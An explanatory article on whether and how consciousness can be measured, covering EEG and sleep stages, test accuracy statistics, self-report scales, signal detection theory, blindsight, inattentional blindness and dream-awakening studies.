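# Whether consciousness can be measured: evidence from reports, sleep, brain activity and drugs

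## What is being measured, and what a measurement would have to do

Consciousness is subjective experience. A person is conscious when there is something it is like to be that person, whether they are feeling a toothache, having a conversation or dreaming. Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, yet several professions have to judge whether it is there. Anaesthetists need to know that a patient feels nothing during an operation. Some patients open their eyes after a severe brain injury but don't answer questions or follow commands, and neurologists need to know whether they are conscious. Sleep researchers want to know how much of the night people spend having experiences.

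These professions can ask people questions, watch how they respond, wake them from sleep or anaesthesia and ask what they remember from before waking, or record and stimulate the brain. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?*, report that researchers had drawn over 200 measures from electroencephalography (EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) in fifteen years. Researchers have been slower to agree on what such measures show, partly because the word "consciousness" covers several things that usually, but not always, occur together.

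### Experience and its usual companions

The philosopher John Searle described consciousness as "what abandons us every night when we fall into dreamless sleep", a line that *Consciousness and Personhood in Medical Care* (2018) quotes for clinicians. It is a good everyday definition, but it assumes that some sleep really is dreamless.

Someone can be conscious in this sense without thinking about themselves. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) distinguish perceptual awareness, which is experience of the world and of one's own body, from self-awareness. They remark that few people doubt that dogs have perceptual experiences, although there is no convincing evidence that dogs reflect on themselves. Reacting to the world is not enough to make something conscious, however. A Venus flytrap and a phone camera both respond to their surroundings, but there is little reason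 to think that either has experiences.

Cleeremans and his co-authors also distinguish what consciousness feels like from what it does, a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block made influential. A conscious person can normally talk about an experience, reason from it and act on it. Most tests rely on abilities like these, so the tester has to infer the feeling from them, and the inference can go wrong at several points.

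Wakefulness, or arousal, is the state in which the eyes open and the body is ready to act. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, still sleep and wake in cycles but show no behaviour that suggests awareness. People who are asleep can still dream. Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, therefore think arousal is probably neither sufficient nor necessary for consciousness.

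Responsiveness means reacting to commands or stimuli. Luppi and colleagues count only behaviour that goes beyond reflex, so a knee jerk does not qualify. To squeeze a hand on request, a person has to hear the request, understand it, be willing to comply and have working muscles. If any of these is missing, an observer sees the same lack of response.

A person can be conscious without being aware of their surroundings. In connected consciousness, what happens around a person shapes what they experience, as when a patient hears the surgeon speak. In disconnected consciousness, the person has experiences but is cut off from the surroundings, and dreaming is the standard example. Some drugs produce it too. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) describes how ketamine, an anaesthetic, can detach people from their body, their environment and their sense of self. A person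 who has no experience at all is also disconnected, as *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues, 2021) points out, so showing that someone is unaware of the room does not show whether they are having any experience.

A report is what a person says or signals about their own experience, and a report given afterwards can contain only what the person still remembers. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reports of woken sleepers into three classes. In "experience", the sleeper recalls some specific content. In "experience without recall", also known as a white dream, the sleeper has a strong impression of having experienced something but cannot say what. In "no experience", the sleeper recalls nothing and has no such impression. A sleeper in this last class may have been unconscious or may have forgotten the experience.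 Reports of no experience after anaesthesia are even more ambiguous, because many anaesthetics impair memory.

### Five people, one after another

The table sets these distinctions against five cases. "Open" marks a cell that nobody can fill in by watching the person.

| Case | Awake | Responsive | Aware of surroundings | Having experience | Able to report it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult, awake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
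| Dreamer | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | If the dream has not faded |
| Patient aware during surgery | Yes | No, because drugs have paralysed the muscles | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Deep sleeper | No | No | Rarely | Open | Uncertain |
| Awake but unresponsive patient | Yes | No | Open | Open | Only after recovery |

Four of these people would normally not squeeze a hand when asked. Two of the four are certainly having experiences, and for the other two the question is open. Unresponsiveness alone is therefore weak evidence that someone is unconscious, yet researchers have long relied on it. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia* (2024), a plan for a brain-imaging study, argues that earlier imaging studies of anaesthetised volunteers usually inferred unconsciousness from a lack of response and compared that state with waking.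 Such studies may actually have compared connected with disconnected consciousness.

In sleep paralysis, a person wakes while the muscle paralysis of dreaming sleep briefly persists, and is conscious and connected but cannot move. Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious and almost completely paralysed. A lucid dreamer, who knows they are dreaming, can sometimes signal to an experimenter by moving their eyes in an agreed pattern, which is why the dreamer's row has "rarely" and not "no". Responses can also suggest more consciousness than there is. Sleepwalkers do complicated things, but it is doubtful how much they experience while doing them.

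### Detecting, grading, identifying

"Measuring consciousness" can mean detecting whether a person is having any experience at all, or grading how conscious the person is. It can also mean identifying what the person is experiencing, for example whether a patient is in pain or whether a volunteer saw a word flashed on a screen.

Researchers often discuss the first two jobs as questions of conscious level and the third as a question of conscious content. Seth, Dienes and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring consciousness*, define level as a property of the whole organism, on a scale from coma or death to vivid wakefulness, and content as whatever is experienced when the level is above zero. Pradhan (2025), in *On the measurability of consciousness*, treats detection as the bottom end of grading, so that on a scale from 0 to 10, zero means consciousness is absent and any higher score means it is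 present. This assumes a single scale, but researchers still argue over whether consciousness comes in degrees or varies along several dimensions.

Level and content call for different instruments. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use after head injuries, scores whether a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. Seth and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive to level but useless for content, and a person's own description as rich in content but a poor guide to level. According to *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* (2017), researchers judge level by eye opening, purposeful response to a spoken command, reaction time and sometimes a brain measure. Apart from the brain measure, these are all signs of wakefulness or responsiveness, so a paralysed patient who hears every word during surgery would get the lowest score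 on them.

Different procedures for identifying what someone is conscious of can give opposite answers about the same person. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they guess well above chance. A researcher who treats accurate choice as the mark of conscious sight must conclude that they see, while one who relies on their own account must conclude that they do not. As Seth and colleagues argue, choosing a measure therefore means assuming a theory of consciousness.

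Good evidence that a patient feels pain is also evidence that the patient is conscious, but a patient who shows no sign of pain may be conscious of something else. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) therefore separate tests for general marks of being conscious from tests for a particular content or ability. They add that a test for consciousness should not become a test of intelligence or voluntary behaviour, which matter only as evidence of experience.

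### What the electrodes pick up

Many of the measures come from EEG, in which electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes that large numbers of brain cells produce together. Researchers describe the signal by its amplitude (how large the swings in voltage are) and its frequency in hertz (how many swings there are per second). They divide the frequencies into bands: delta from about 0.5 to 4 hertz, theta up to about 8, alpha up to about 12, beta above that, and gamma starting somewhere between 20 and 30 hertz. The borders vary slightly between laboratories.

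In 1929 Hans Berger, the German psychiatrist who introduced human EEG, described the association between waking consciousness and a low-amplitude, irregular signal. The characteristic signal of deep sleep is the slow wave, a large swing in the delta band that appears when many cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fall silent and resume firing more or less in step.

Sleep laboratories combine EEG with electrodes beside the eyes and on the chin, which record eye movements and muscle tension. A technician usually uses these signals to assign each 30 seconds of the night to waking or to one of four stages. Three are non-REM stages, which run from light to deep sleep, and the fourth is REM sleep, named for its rapid eye movements. Wong and colleagues summarise the standard signs as follows.

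| Stage | Brain activity | Eyes | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Low and fast, with alpha waves when the person relaxes with closed eyes | Active | Tense |
| N1 (falling asleep) | Slowing towards theta | Slow rolling | Less tense |
| N2 (light sleep) | Spindles, which are short bursts at 12–16 hertz, and K-complexes, which are single large waves | Still | Looser again |
| N3 (deep or slow-wave sleep) | Trains of large delta waves | Still | Minimal tension |
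| REM | Low amplitude with a mix of faster frequencies, resembling waking | Rapid movements | Limp |

The technician can do all of this without asking the sleeper anything. The stages in the table are categories of brain, eye and muscle activity. Only sleepers' reports can settle whether these stages match experience, for example whether people dream in REM, when the brain looks awake, and experience nothing in N3, when it looks least awake.

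### Scoring a test

Suppose a laboratory has devised a brain score and tested it on 200 people, half of them conscious and half unconscious. The results below are invented.

| Brain score | Conscious people | Unconscious people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 |
| Low | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The researchers now have to choose a threshold, the score at which they will call a person conscious. If only a high score counts, the test correctly identifies 70 of the 100 conscious people, a sensitivity of 70%, and 90 of the 100 unconscious people, a specificity of 90%. Moving the threshold raises one of these figures and lowers the other. If a middle score counts as well, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 60%.

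The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the score separates the groups without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of unconscious people who wrongly pass, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen conscious person scores higher than a randomly chosen unconscious person, with a tie counting as half. In the invented data, the conscious person scores higher in 75% of such pairs and the two tie in 19%, so the AUC is 0.75 plus half of 0.19, or about 0.85. A score no better than chance would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score would have an AUC of 1.

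The chance that a particular result is right depends on these figures and on what proportion of the people tested are conscious. Suppose doctors use the high threshold on 1,000 unresponsive patients, 100 of whom are conscious. The test identifies 70 of those as conscious, along with 90 of the 900 who are not, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the doctors plan to do next. Bayne and colleagues note that people who worry most about overlooking a conscious being may want a more sensitive test even if it is less specific.

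A test can also have high specificity but lower sensitivity. Following a command, for example, is good evidence that a human patient is conscious, but a conscious patient may fail to do so because they are deaf or do not understand the words. Failure is therefore only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

Somebody had to sort the 200 people into conscious and unconscious before anyone could calculate these percentages, and, as Bayne and colleagues observe, a researcher with an independent way of doing that would not need the test. The maker of a thermometer can compare it with one that works on another principle, or put both in melting ice. Pradhan lists such a reference among the conditions for any measurement. For experience, the only reference is the report of the person who has it. *From detection to decision* (2026) contrasts this with blood pressure and blood glucose, which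 an outsider can measure. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Gamez quotes in *The Measurement of Consciousness*, wrote, "Consciousness just is not the sort of thing that can be measured directly." Philosophers of science call the general difficulty the problem of coordination, which Michel explains in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* as the problem of knowing whether a procedure measures what its users intend it to measure.

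Reports also support the table's conscious column better than its unconscious one. Someone who wakes and describes a dream has given fairly good evidence of experience, even though people sometimes make up stories on waking. Someone who wakes and describes nothing may have had no experience or may have forgotten it, and Nilsen and colleagues point out that nobody can vouch for an absence of experience, because nobody can experience it. In the invented table, ten people whom the researchers classed as unconscious had high scores, and these count against the test. If some of the ten had been dreaming and forgot, the test was right and the researchers misclassified them, but the researchers can't tell from the table whether this happened.

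## Asking people: what self-reports show and where they mislead

Self-reports are easiest to collect from adults who are awake and willing to answer. The experimenter knows what was on the screen, can ask about it within seconds and can repeat the procedure hundreds of times. Forgetting is also much less of a problem than with people woken from sleep, who may report nothing either because they experienced nothing or because they forgot. Even so, people often guess what they were shown more accurately than their reports suggest, and researchers disagree about why.

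### One trial, step by step

A typical trial starts with a small cross in the middle of a screen, which keeps the volunteer's eyes still. A stimulus, such as a patch of stripes tilted left or right, then appears for a few hundredths of a second. Another image, the mask, follows almost at once and makes the stripes hard to see. The volunteer has to choose "left" or "right", guessing if necessary, which researchers call a forced choice. Then the volunteer rates the experience, for instance by saying how clearly the stripes appeared.

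Experimenters often adjust the brightness, duration or mask until people report seeing the stimulus on about half of the trials. They can then compare "seen" and "unseen" trials on which the screen showed the same thing. In *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of these methods, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) call the choice an objective measure because the experimenter can mark it right or wrong. The rating is a subjective measure, which only the volunteer can check.

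Self-reports and task performance have given different results from the start. In the 1880s Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves by comparing slightly different pressures on a finger, and rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt a difference. On trials they rated 0, they still picked the stronger pressure well over half the time.

### Scales, confidence and money

People use the Perceptual Awareness Scale to rate how clear their experience was. Its inventors, Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard, flashed coloured triangles, circles and squares and let volunteers make up their own categories. The volunteers settled on four: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear image. They used "brief glimpse" when they sensed that something had appeared but could not make out its shape or colour. The scale is now the usual choice, although Michel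 argues that nobody has shown that its steps track degrees of consciousness.

In a confidence rating, volunteers report how sure they are that their choice was right. If they choose correctly more often than chance while saying that they are guessing, researchers may conclude that the stimulus influenced them unconsciously.

In post-decision wagering, volunteers bet money on whether each of their choices was right. Someone who does better than chance but stakes no more on right answers than on wrong ones apparently doesn't know when they are right. The method's inventors hoped that money would tempt people to act on hunches they would otherwise not report. But many people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) varied the stakes separately from the visibility of the stimulus, and found that the size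 of the stakes changed how people wagered even when visibility stayed the same.

These methods can classify the same trial in opposite ways. Suppose a volunteer notices a flicker, has no idea which way the stripes tilted, and correctly guesses "left". On the awareness scale this is a brief glimpse, and many researchers would count the trial as conscious. But the volunteer has no confidence in the answer, so by that measure the trial is unconscious. If the volunteer is asked to bet on the answer, the result depends partly on whether they like to gamble. Conversely, volunteers who had to judge the orientation of a faint pattern sometimes reported confidence without visibility. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* suggests that they may have had access to the tilt while missing the pattern's other features.

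Larger comparisons have not settled which scale is best. Sandberg and colleagues gave volunteers the same masked task with three four-point scales that differed only in their instructions. Clarity ratings followed performance most closely, then confidence ratings, then wagers. Wierzchoń and colleagues also found clarity ratings the most sensitive when people gave them after identifying the stimulus, but confidence ratings did better when the rating came first. Jimenez and colleagues take this as a sign that even clarity ratings draw partly on what people know about the choice they have just made.

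### Two observers with the same eyesight

People also differ in how much evidence they want before they say "seen". Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, separates this criterion from the ability to see.

Suppose every look at the screen produces some amount of evidence in the observer's visual system. Even a blank screen produces some, because nerve cells fire at random. Over many blank trials, the evidence follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the stimulus is present, the curve shifts up to an average of 1. The two curves overlap, so nobody can be right every time. Each observer has to adopt a cut-off, or criterion, and say "seen" when the evidence exceeds it.

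Anna puts her cut-off at 0.5, halfway between the two averages. Ben is more cautious and puts his at 1.5.

| Observer | Cut-off | Says "seen" when the stimulus is there | Says "seen" when the screen is blank | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so that 69% becomes 0.5, 31% becomes −0.5 and 7% becomes −1.5. Sensitivity is z(hits) − z(false alarms), which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for Anna and −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for Ben. Bias is −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]/2, which is 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben. A positive value means a preference for answering "no". An experimenter who never showed a blank screen would have only the hit rates, 69% and 31%, and would conclude that Anna's eyesight was much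 better.

Now the experimenter shows two screens in a row, only one of which contains the stimulus, and asks which it was. Each observer can pick the screen that produced more evidence, so their cut-offs no longer matter. On these assumptions, both are right 76% of the time. On about 65% of trials, neither screen reaches Ben's cut-off, so he would deny having seen anything on either, but he would still pick the right screen on 71% of those trials. He would seem to perceive things unconsciously, even though the calculation includes only one kind of evidence and a cautious way of answering.

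The psychologist Charles Eriksen raised this objection in 1960 against claims of subliminal perception, and many researchers then preferred forced choices to reports. But a forced choice measures what information affects a person's answer, and information might do that without any experience. We cannot tell from signal detection theory whether Ben dimly saw the stimulus on the trials when he denied seeing it, because nothing in the bell curves marks the amount of evidence at which experience begins.

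One way round the cut-off is to have people compare two of their own decisions and bet on the one more likely to be right. Peters and Lau did this with masked stimuli and found that observers bet better than chance as soon as they could discriminate better than chance. Ian Phillips (2021) analyses this study in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, where he defends the view that perception should count as conscious until shown otherwise. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues instead that many standard procedures too rarely classify perception as unconscious.

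### Blindsight

Blindsight is the most famous case of people performing better than their reports suggest. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a patient, DB, who reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how DB, when asked to reach for lights he said he couldn't see, placed his finger close to them. He also distinguished an X from an O, and horizontal from vertical lines, well above chance. Most researchers have since taken blindsight to show that vision can guide deliberate choices without any awareness.

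Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that blindsight patients are more like Ben, with weak, strange visual experiences that they are very reluctant to call seeing. Much of his evidence concerns GY, who lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident at the age of eight. When experimenters asked GY whether a stimulus was present, his bias was about 2, twice Ben's. When they asked him to choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus, it was about 0.

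The wording of the instructions also affected GY's reports. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at various places in his blind field. When told to press a key if he saw something, he pressed almost only for stimuli near the centre of his vision, a region for which some cortex had survived. When told to press if he was aware of something, he responded across large parts of the blind field. Phillips thinks the change of wording moved GY's cut-off for responding.

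Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, agree that blindsight patients are sometimes aware of something but doubt that this awareness explains what the patients can do. A vague sense that something happened would not help the patient GY tell one stimulus from another. They also suggest that patients may have learned to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements.

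Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he performed equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. General timidity cannot explain the gap, because he was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field. However, his high bets there matched his correct answers less well.

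Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind person can tell from a traffic light's position that it is red, as accurately as someone who sees the colour. GY's experiences on the two sides may differ so much that he applies a different standard to each. Michel and Lau object that he had years of practice with these experiences and still could not tell which trials he had got right.

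The dispute is about where the cut-off is. Phillips thinks it belongs to the decision about how to answer, so a signal below it can still be conscious. Michel and Lau think perception may have a cut-off of its own. They point out that brain cells that respond to elephants fire now and then while a person is reading, and nobody sees a faint elephant as a result. If Michel and Lau are right, Ben's denials might be accurate.

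When an experiment seems to favour one side, the other can usually explain the result. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tested two macaques with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys' sensitivity was higher in a forced choice than in a yes-or-no task, as GY's is for stationary stimuli, and a fixed cautious cut-off cannot produce that difference. Phillips answers that a cut-off that varies from trial to trial would make yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it is. Michel and Lau ask why GY's cut-off should vary for stationary stimuli but not for moving ones, unless he has no experience of the stationary ones to keep it stable.

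Some patients fit Phillips's description better when tested with finer scales. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR, in two experiments. A third experiment, with a more detailed scale, suggested that GR had poor conscious vision. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) found that whether their patient, SL, appeared to have blindsight depended on the scale. Michel and Lau note, however, that SL performed at chance in four of five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time.

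On this evidence, a blindsight patient who denies seeing something may still have experienced it. But the gap between what GY could do and what he reported is large, and caution alone explains it poorly. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, expects the disagreement to continue even with better scales and more blank trials, because both sides can explain the same answers.

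### The unexpected red line

Blindsight is rare, but almost anyone can miss something obvious while concentrating on something else. When viewers watch a film of a basketball game and count the passes, about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many have concluded that people don't see what they don't attend to. Their evidence is usually that people answer "no" when asked whether anything unusual happened.

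Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested whether that "no" was accurate in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. Each person could take part only once because the test relies on surprise, so the researchers pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from a single observer.

In the first experiment, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at the same moment near the left or right edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these 107 about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% answered correctly.

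That could happen if everyone had a faint impression of the line, or if about 27 of every 100 people knew the side and the rest guessed. Pooled answers cannot distinguish between these possibilities. To see whether a few unsure people had produced the result, the researchers ran a much larger version and asked for confidence ratings. The 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still located the line better than chance as a group, with a d′ of 0.34 (about 60% correct).

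In the last experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a screen, and for some of them a green or orange shape crossed the screen for five seconds during the task. Of the people shown a shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those shown no shape. The measured bias was 0.45, meaning that both groups said "yes" less often than an unbiased observer with the same sensitivity would have. People may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, or worried that reporting it would suggest they had neglected the counting.

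The people who reported nothing in this experiment were above chance on the shape's colour and form but not on its location. The effects were small, with d′ values of 0.12 and 0.23, which correspond to roughly 52% and 55% correct, against 50% for guessing. The experiments show that people who answer "no" may still have taken in some information about the object, and that some of the "no" answers come from caution. They don't show that people were conscious of this information, though Nartker and colleagues tentatively conclude that they probably were, because their judgements about the object were deliberate.

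### Whether experience outruns report

Cautious people may leave out experiences they could have reported, but Ned Block suggests that people also have experiences they could not report even if they wanted to. In his terms, phenomenal consciousness (what an experience feels like) overflows access consciousness (what a person can report, reason from and act on).

Ned Block's main evidence that people experience more than they can report is an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows. When he asked for all the letters, people could usually name three to five, although many felt that they had seen them all. In other trials, he sounded a tone just after the letters vanished, and its pitch told people which row to report. They could then name most of that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row he would ask for, information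 about nearly all the letters must have survived for a moment. Block concludes that people experienced all twelve letters in detail, but that most of the letters faded before they could name them.

His critics accept the result but dispute the conclusion. They argue that the surviving information might have been unconscious until the tone directed attention to it. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues think that the impression of a richly detailed scene is an illusion. People can examine any detail they like, so they wrongly believe that they were already conscious of every detail. Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, defends a theory that a mental state is conscious only if the person somehow represents being in it, which leaves no room for experience beyond the reach of all cognition.

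Experimenters have tried to narrow the gap by asking people to judge their own answers. In *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (2025), people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance even when they relied on the fleeting memory that Sperling discovered, though less well than with ordinary short-term memory. Block's supporters can say that these judgements capture only part of a rich experience, while his critics can say that there was less experience to judge. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* reports Overgaard's view that overflow is possible in theory but very hard to demonstrate. Proving it would require evidence of an experience that the person could not convey.

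### Leaving the report out

Block's distinction also complicates brain research. When volunteers press a button for "seen", they decide, plan and move as well as see, so comparing "seen" with "unseen" trials picks up the brain activity behind all of these.

No-report experiments try to remove the effects of reporting, often with binocular rivalry. The experimenter shows a different image to each eye, and the viewer sees one image for a few seconds, then the other, although nothing on the screen has changed. If the images are stripes drifting in opposite directions, the eyes tend to follow whichever stripes the person sees. Researchers first check the eye movements against button presses in which people report what they see. Then they take the buttons away and use the eye movements to work out what each person is seeing.

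No-report experiments have cast doubt on some supposed signs of consciousness. One is the P3b, an EEG wave that appears about a third of a second or more after a stimulus that a person notices and has to respond to. In the no-report experiments in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, the size of the wave did not follow how strongly people perceived the stimulus, so the wave may reflect the task and not the experience.

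Block thinks that not asking people to press a button isn't enough, because people who have nothing to do but watch will think about what they see, and may think different things about each image. He calls this the bored monkey problem, and according to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* he uses it to explain why some no-report studies still find activity in the front of the brain. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings from inside the human skull, accepts that no-report designs separate experience from outward responses but not from unreported judgements.

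Block's remedy is a "no-cognition" experiment, in which what a person sees changes without them noticing. He cites a rivalry study by Jan Brascamp and colleagues, who showed each eye moving dots and kept changing the dots' real direction, so that switches between the eyes no longer stood out. Switches that people were unlikely to notice had less effect on frontal activity. *The No-Report Paradigm* replies that the frontal areas may be involved in becoming aware of the switches without starting them. The remedy also brings back the difficulty with overflow, because if people don't notice a switch, the experimenters have little ground for saying that they experienced it.

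Experimenters trust the eye movements in rivalry because those movements agreed with what people had reported. If the two had disagreed, nobody would have concluded that people were wrong about which stripes they saw. Forced choices also depend on reports, since GY's good guesses became a puzzle about consciousness only because he said he saw nothing.

Experimenters can also improve reports by adding blank trials, changing the wording, paying for accuracy and comparing one person's answers on several scales. These checks help detect cautious or careless answers, but not an experience that has no effect on what a person says or does. Gamez therefore proposes that researchers state their assumption that every conscious state during an experiment is available for report. He allows that unreportable experience may well exist outside the laboratory, but an experimenter who allowed for it during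 an experiment could never call any trial unconscious.

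## Waking sleepers and asking what they experienced

A sleeper has to wake up before they can say what they were experiencing. Sleep researchers try to ask soon after the experience, but they still disagree about how much people forget or make up in between.

### One awakening

In the standard method, serial awakening, experimenters record a sleeping volunteer's EEG, wake them many times and ask each time what they had just been experiencing. *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm* (Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues, 2013) describes a version that later studies adopted.

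The seven volunteers practised at home for two weeks, filling in the questionnaire every morning. In the laboratory they slept in a net of 256 electrodes. Every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever the sleep stage, a computer played a sound for a second and a half. The volunteer signalled that they had heard it, lay still with their eyes closed and answered questions over an intercom. The first question was what had last been going through their mind before the sound. Any mental activity counted, including a bare thought. Volunteers who could describe something then estimated how long it had lasted and how much it resembled thinking or perceiving. Those who had experienced nothing, or could not remember what they had experienced, went back to sleep.

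Asking only about the last moment before waking lets experimenters match the answer to a particular stretch of the recording. Someone who recounts a whole dream may be describing events from ten minutes earlier, and the experimenters would not know which brain activity to compare with the report.

Of the 741 answers, 45% described an experience, 33% were white dreams and 22% were "no experience". People differed a great deal. In N3, the deepest stage, one volunteer never described any content, while another did after almost half of the awakenings.

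Repeated waking also disturbs the sleep being studied. The volunteers woke about 18 times a night and slept for about five hours. One spent four extra nights with half as many awakenings, and the proportions of the three answers did not change significantly. However, two of the seven reported fewer experiences from non-REM sleep on the later nights of a run, so broken sleep may affect some people's reports.

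### How REM sleep became dream sleep

Researchers were waking sleepers before anyone knew about REM sleep. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025), a review of awakening studies, describes a 1937 experiment in which Alfred Loomis and his colleagues woke a volunteer by twisting a doorknob. The volunteer said that someone had made a noise like a train. The volunteer had been in the deep sleep now called N3, but the experimenters attributed the dream to a minute of lighter sleep between the sound and the report.

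After the discovery of REM sleep in the early 1950s, William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman woke volunteers repeatedly over many nights. In 1957 they reported that the volunteers recalled dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep and only 7% from non-REM sleep. Dement and Edward Wolpert then linked the direction of sleepers' eye movements to where the sleepers said they had been looking in their dreams. If dreams occurred only in REM sleep, a technician could have told whether a sleeper was having an experience from recordings of EEG, eye movements and muscle activity.

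Contrary evidence soon came from a 1959 study, in which people who remembered dreams on most nights reported them after 53% of non-REM awakenings, and people who seldom remembered any did so after 17%. Defenders of the REM theory suggested that the non-REM dreamers were remembering dreams from an earlier REM period, or had dreamt while waking up. In 1962 David Foulkes weakened the first explanation by collecting dreams from sleepers who had not yet had any REM sleep. He also replaced the question "What were you dreaming?" with "What was going through your mind?" Someone who had been thinking about the next day's shopping would probably answer "nothing" to the first question but not to the second.

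The table gives the share of awakenings after which people described some content. The middle row comes from Tore Nielsen's review of 35 studies.

| Source | N1 | N2 | N3 | All non-REM | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dement and Kleitman, 1957 | – | – | – | 7% | 80% |
| Nielsen, studies from 1953 to 2000 | – | – | – | 43% | 82% |
| Stucky, 69 studies from 2000 to 2024 | 85% | 53% | 51% | 60% | 83% |

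Wong and colleagues treat it as established that people report an experience about 85% of the time when woken from REM sleep and 40–60% of the time when woken from non-REM. Non-REM takes up roughly three quarters of a normal night, so at these rates people have more of their sleeping experiences during non-REM than during REM. Reports from REM tend to be longer and more vivid. But some people report nothing when woken from REM, so knowing the sleep stage isn't enough to tell whether a sleeper is conscious.

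The non-REM figure has risen about eightfold since 1957, while the REM figure has hardly changed. Foulkes's wider question probably accounts for some of the rise. How the experimenter wakes people also seems to matter. Across the studies Stucky compared, people described experiences about 10 percentage points more often when someone called their name than when an alarm sounded, and the effect came from non-REM sleep. People also described experiences about 14 points more often in home studies than in laboratory studies.

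An alarm cannot change what someone experienced before it went off, so Stucky infers that many sleepers who report nothing have forgotten a dream. The inference is sound, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain because the studies also differed in other ways. A "no experience" answer depends partly on what happens in the seconds after waking.

### Less slow activity at the back of the brain

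People woken from the same sleep stage sometimes report an experience and sometimes report nothing, so researchers can compare the two cases within that stage. This avoids many of the other differences between, say, REM sleep and deep sleep. Siclari, Baird and colleagues made this comparison in *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), using 233 awakenings of 32 untrained people and 815 awakenings of seven people trained to report their experiences. They analysed the last 20 seconds before each alarm and used 256 electrodes to estimate where in the cortex the activity came from.

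In N2 sleep, people who went on to report an experience had less slow activity (1–4 hertz) in a region at the back of the brain that covers much of the visual cortex and the adjacent parietal cortex. The rest of the cortex could be full of slow waves at the time. The researchers call this region the posterior hot zone. They found a largely overlapping region in REM sleep, but could compare only ten people because few reported nothing after REM. They think that neurons' silent spells during slow waves stop areas of cortex from influencing one another in the way experience requires.

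Fast activity (20–50 hertz) was less consistent. In non-REM sleep, it was higher in the hot zone before reports of experience, but the increase spread forward into the temporal and frontal lobes. In REM sleep, the increase appeared in those forward areas.

Fast activity also varied with what people said they had dreamt. When trained volunteers reported a face, they had shown more fast activity near an area that responds to faces during waking. Dreams with speech were accompanied by more fast activity near Wernicke's area, which helps people understand language. The differences were small and only just passed the usual statistical test. Still, if someone had invented a face on waking, we would not expect extra activity near the face area beforehand.

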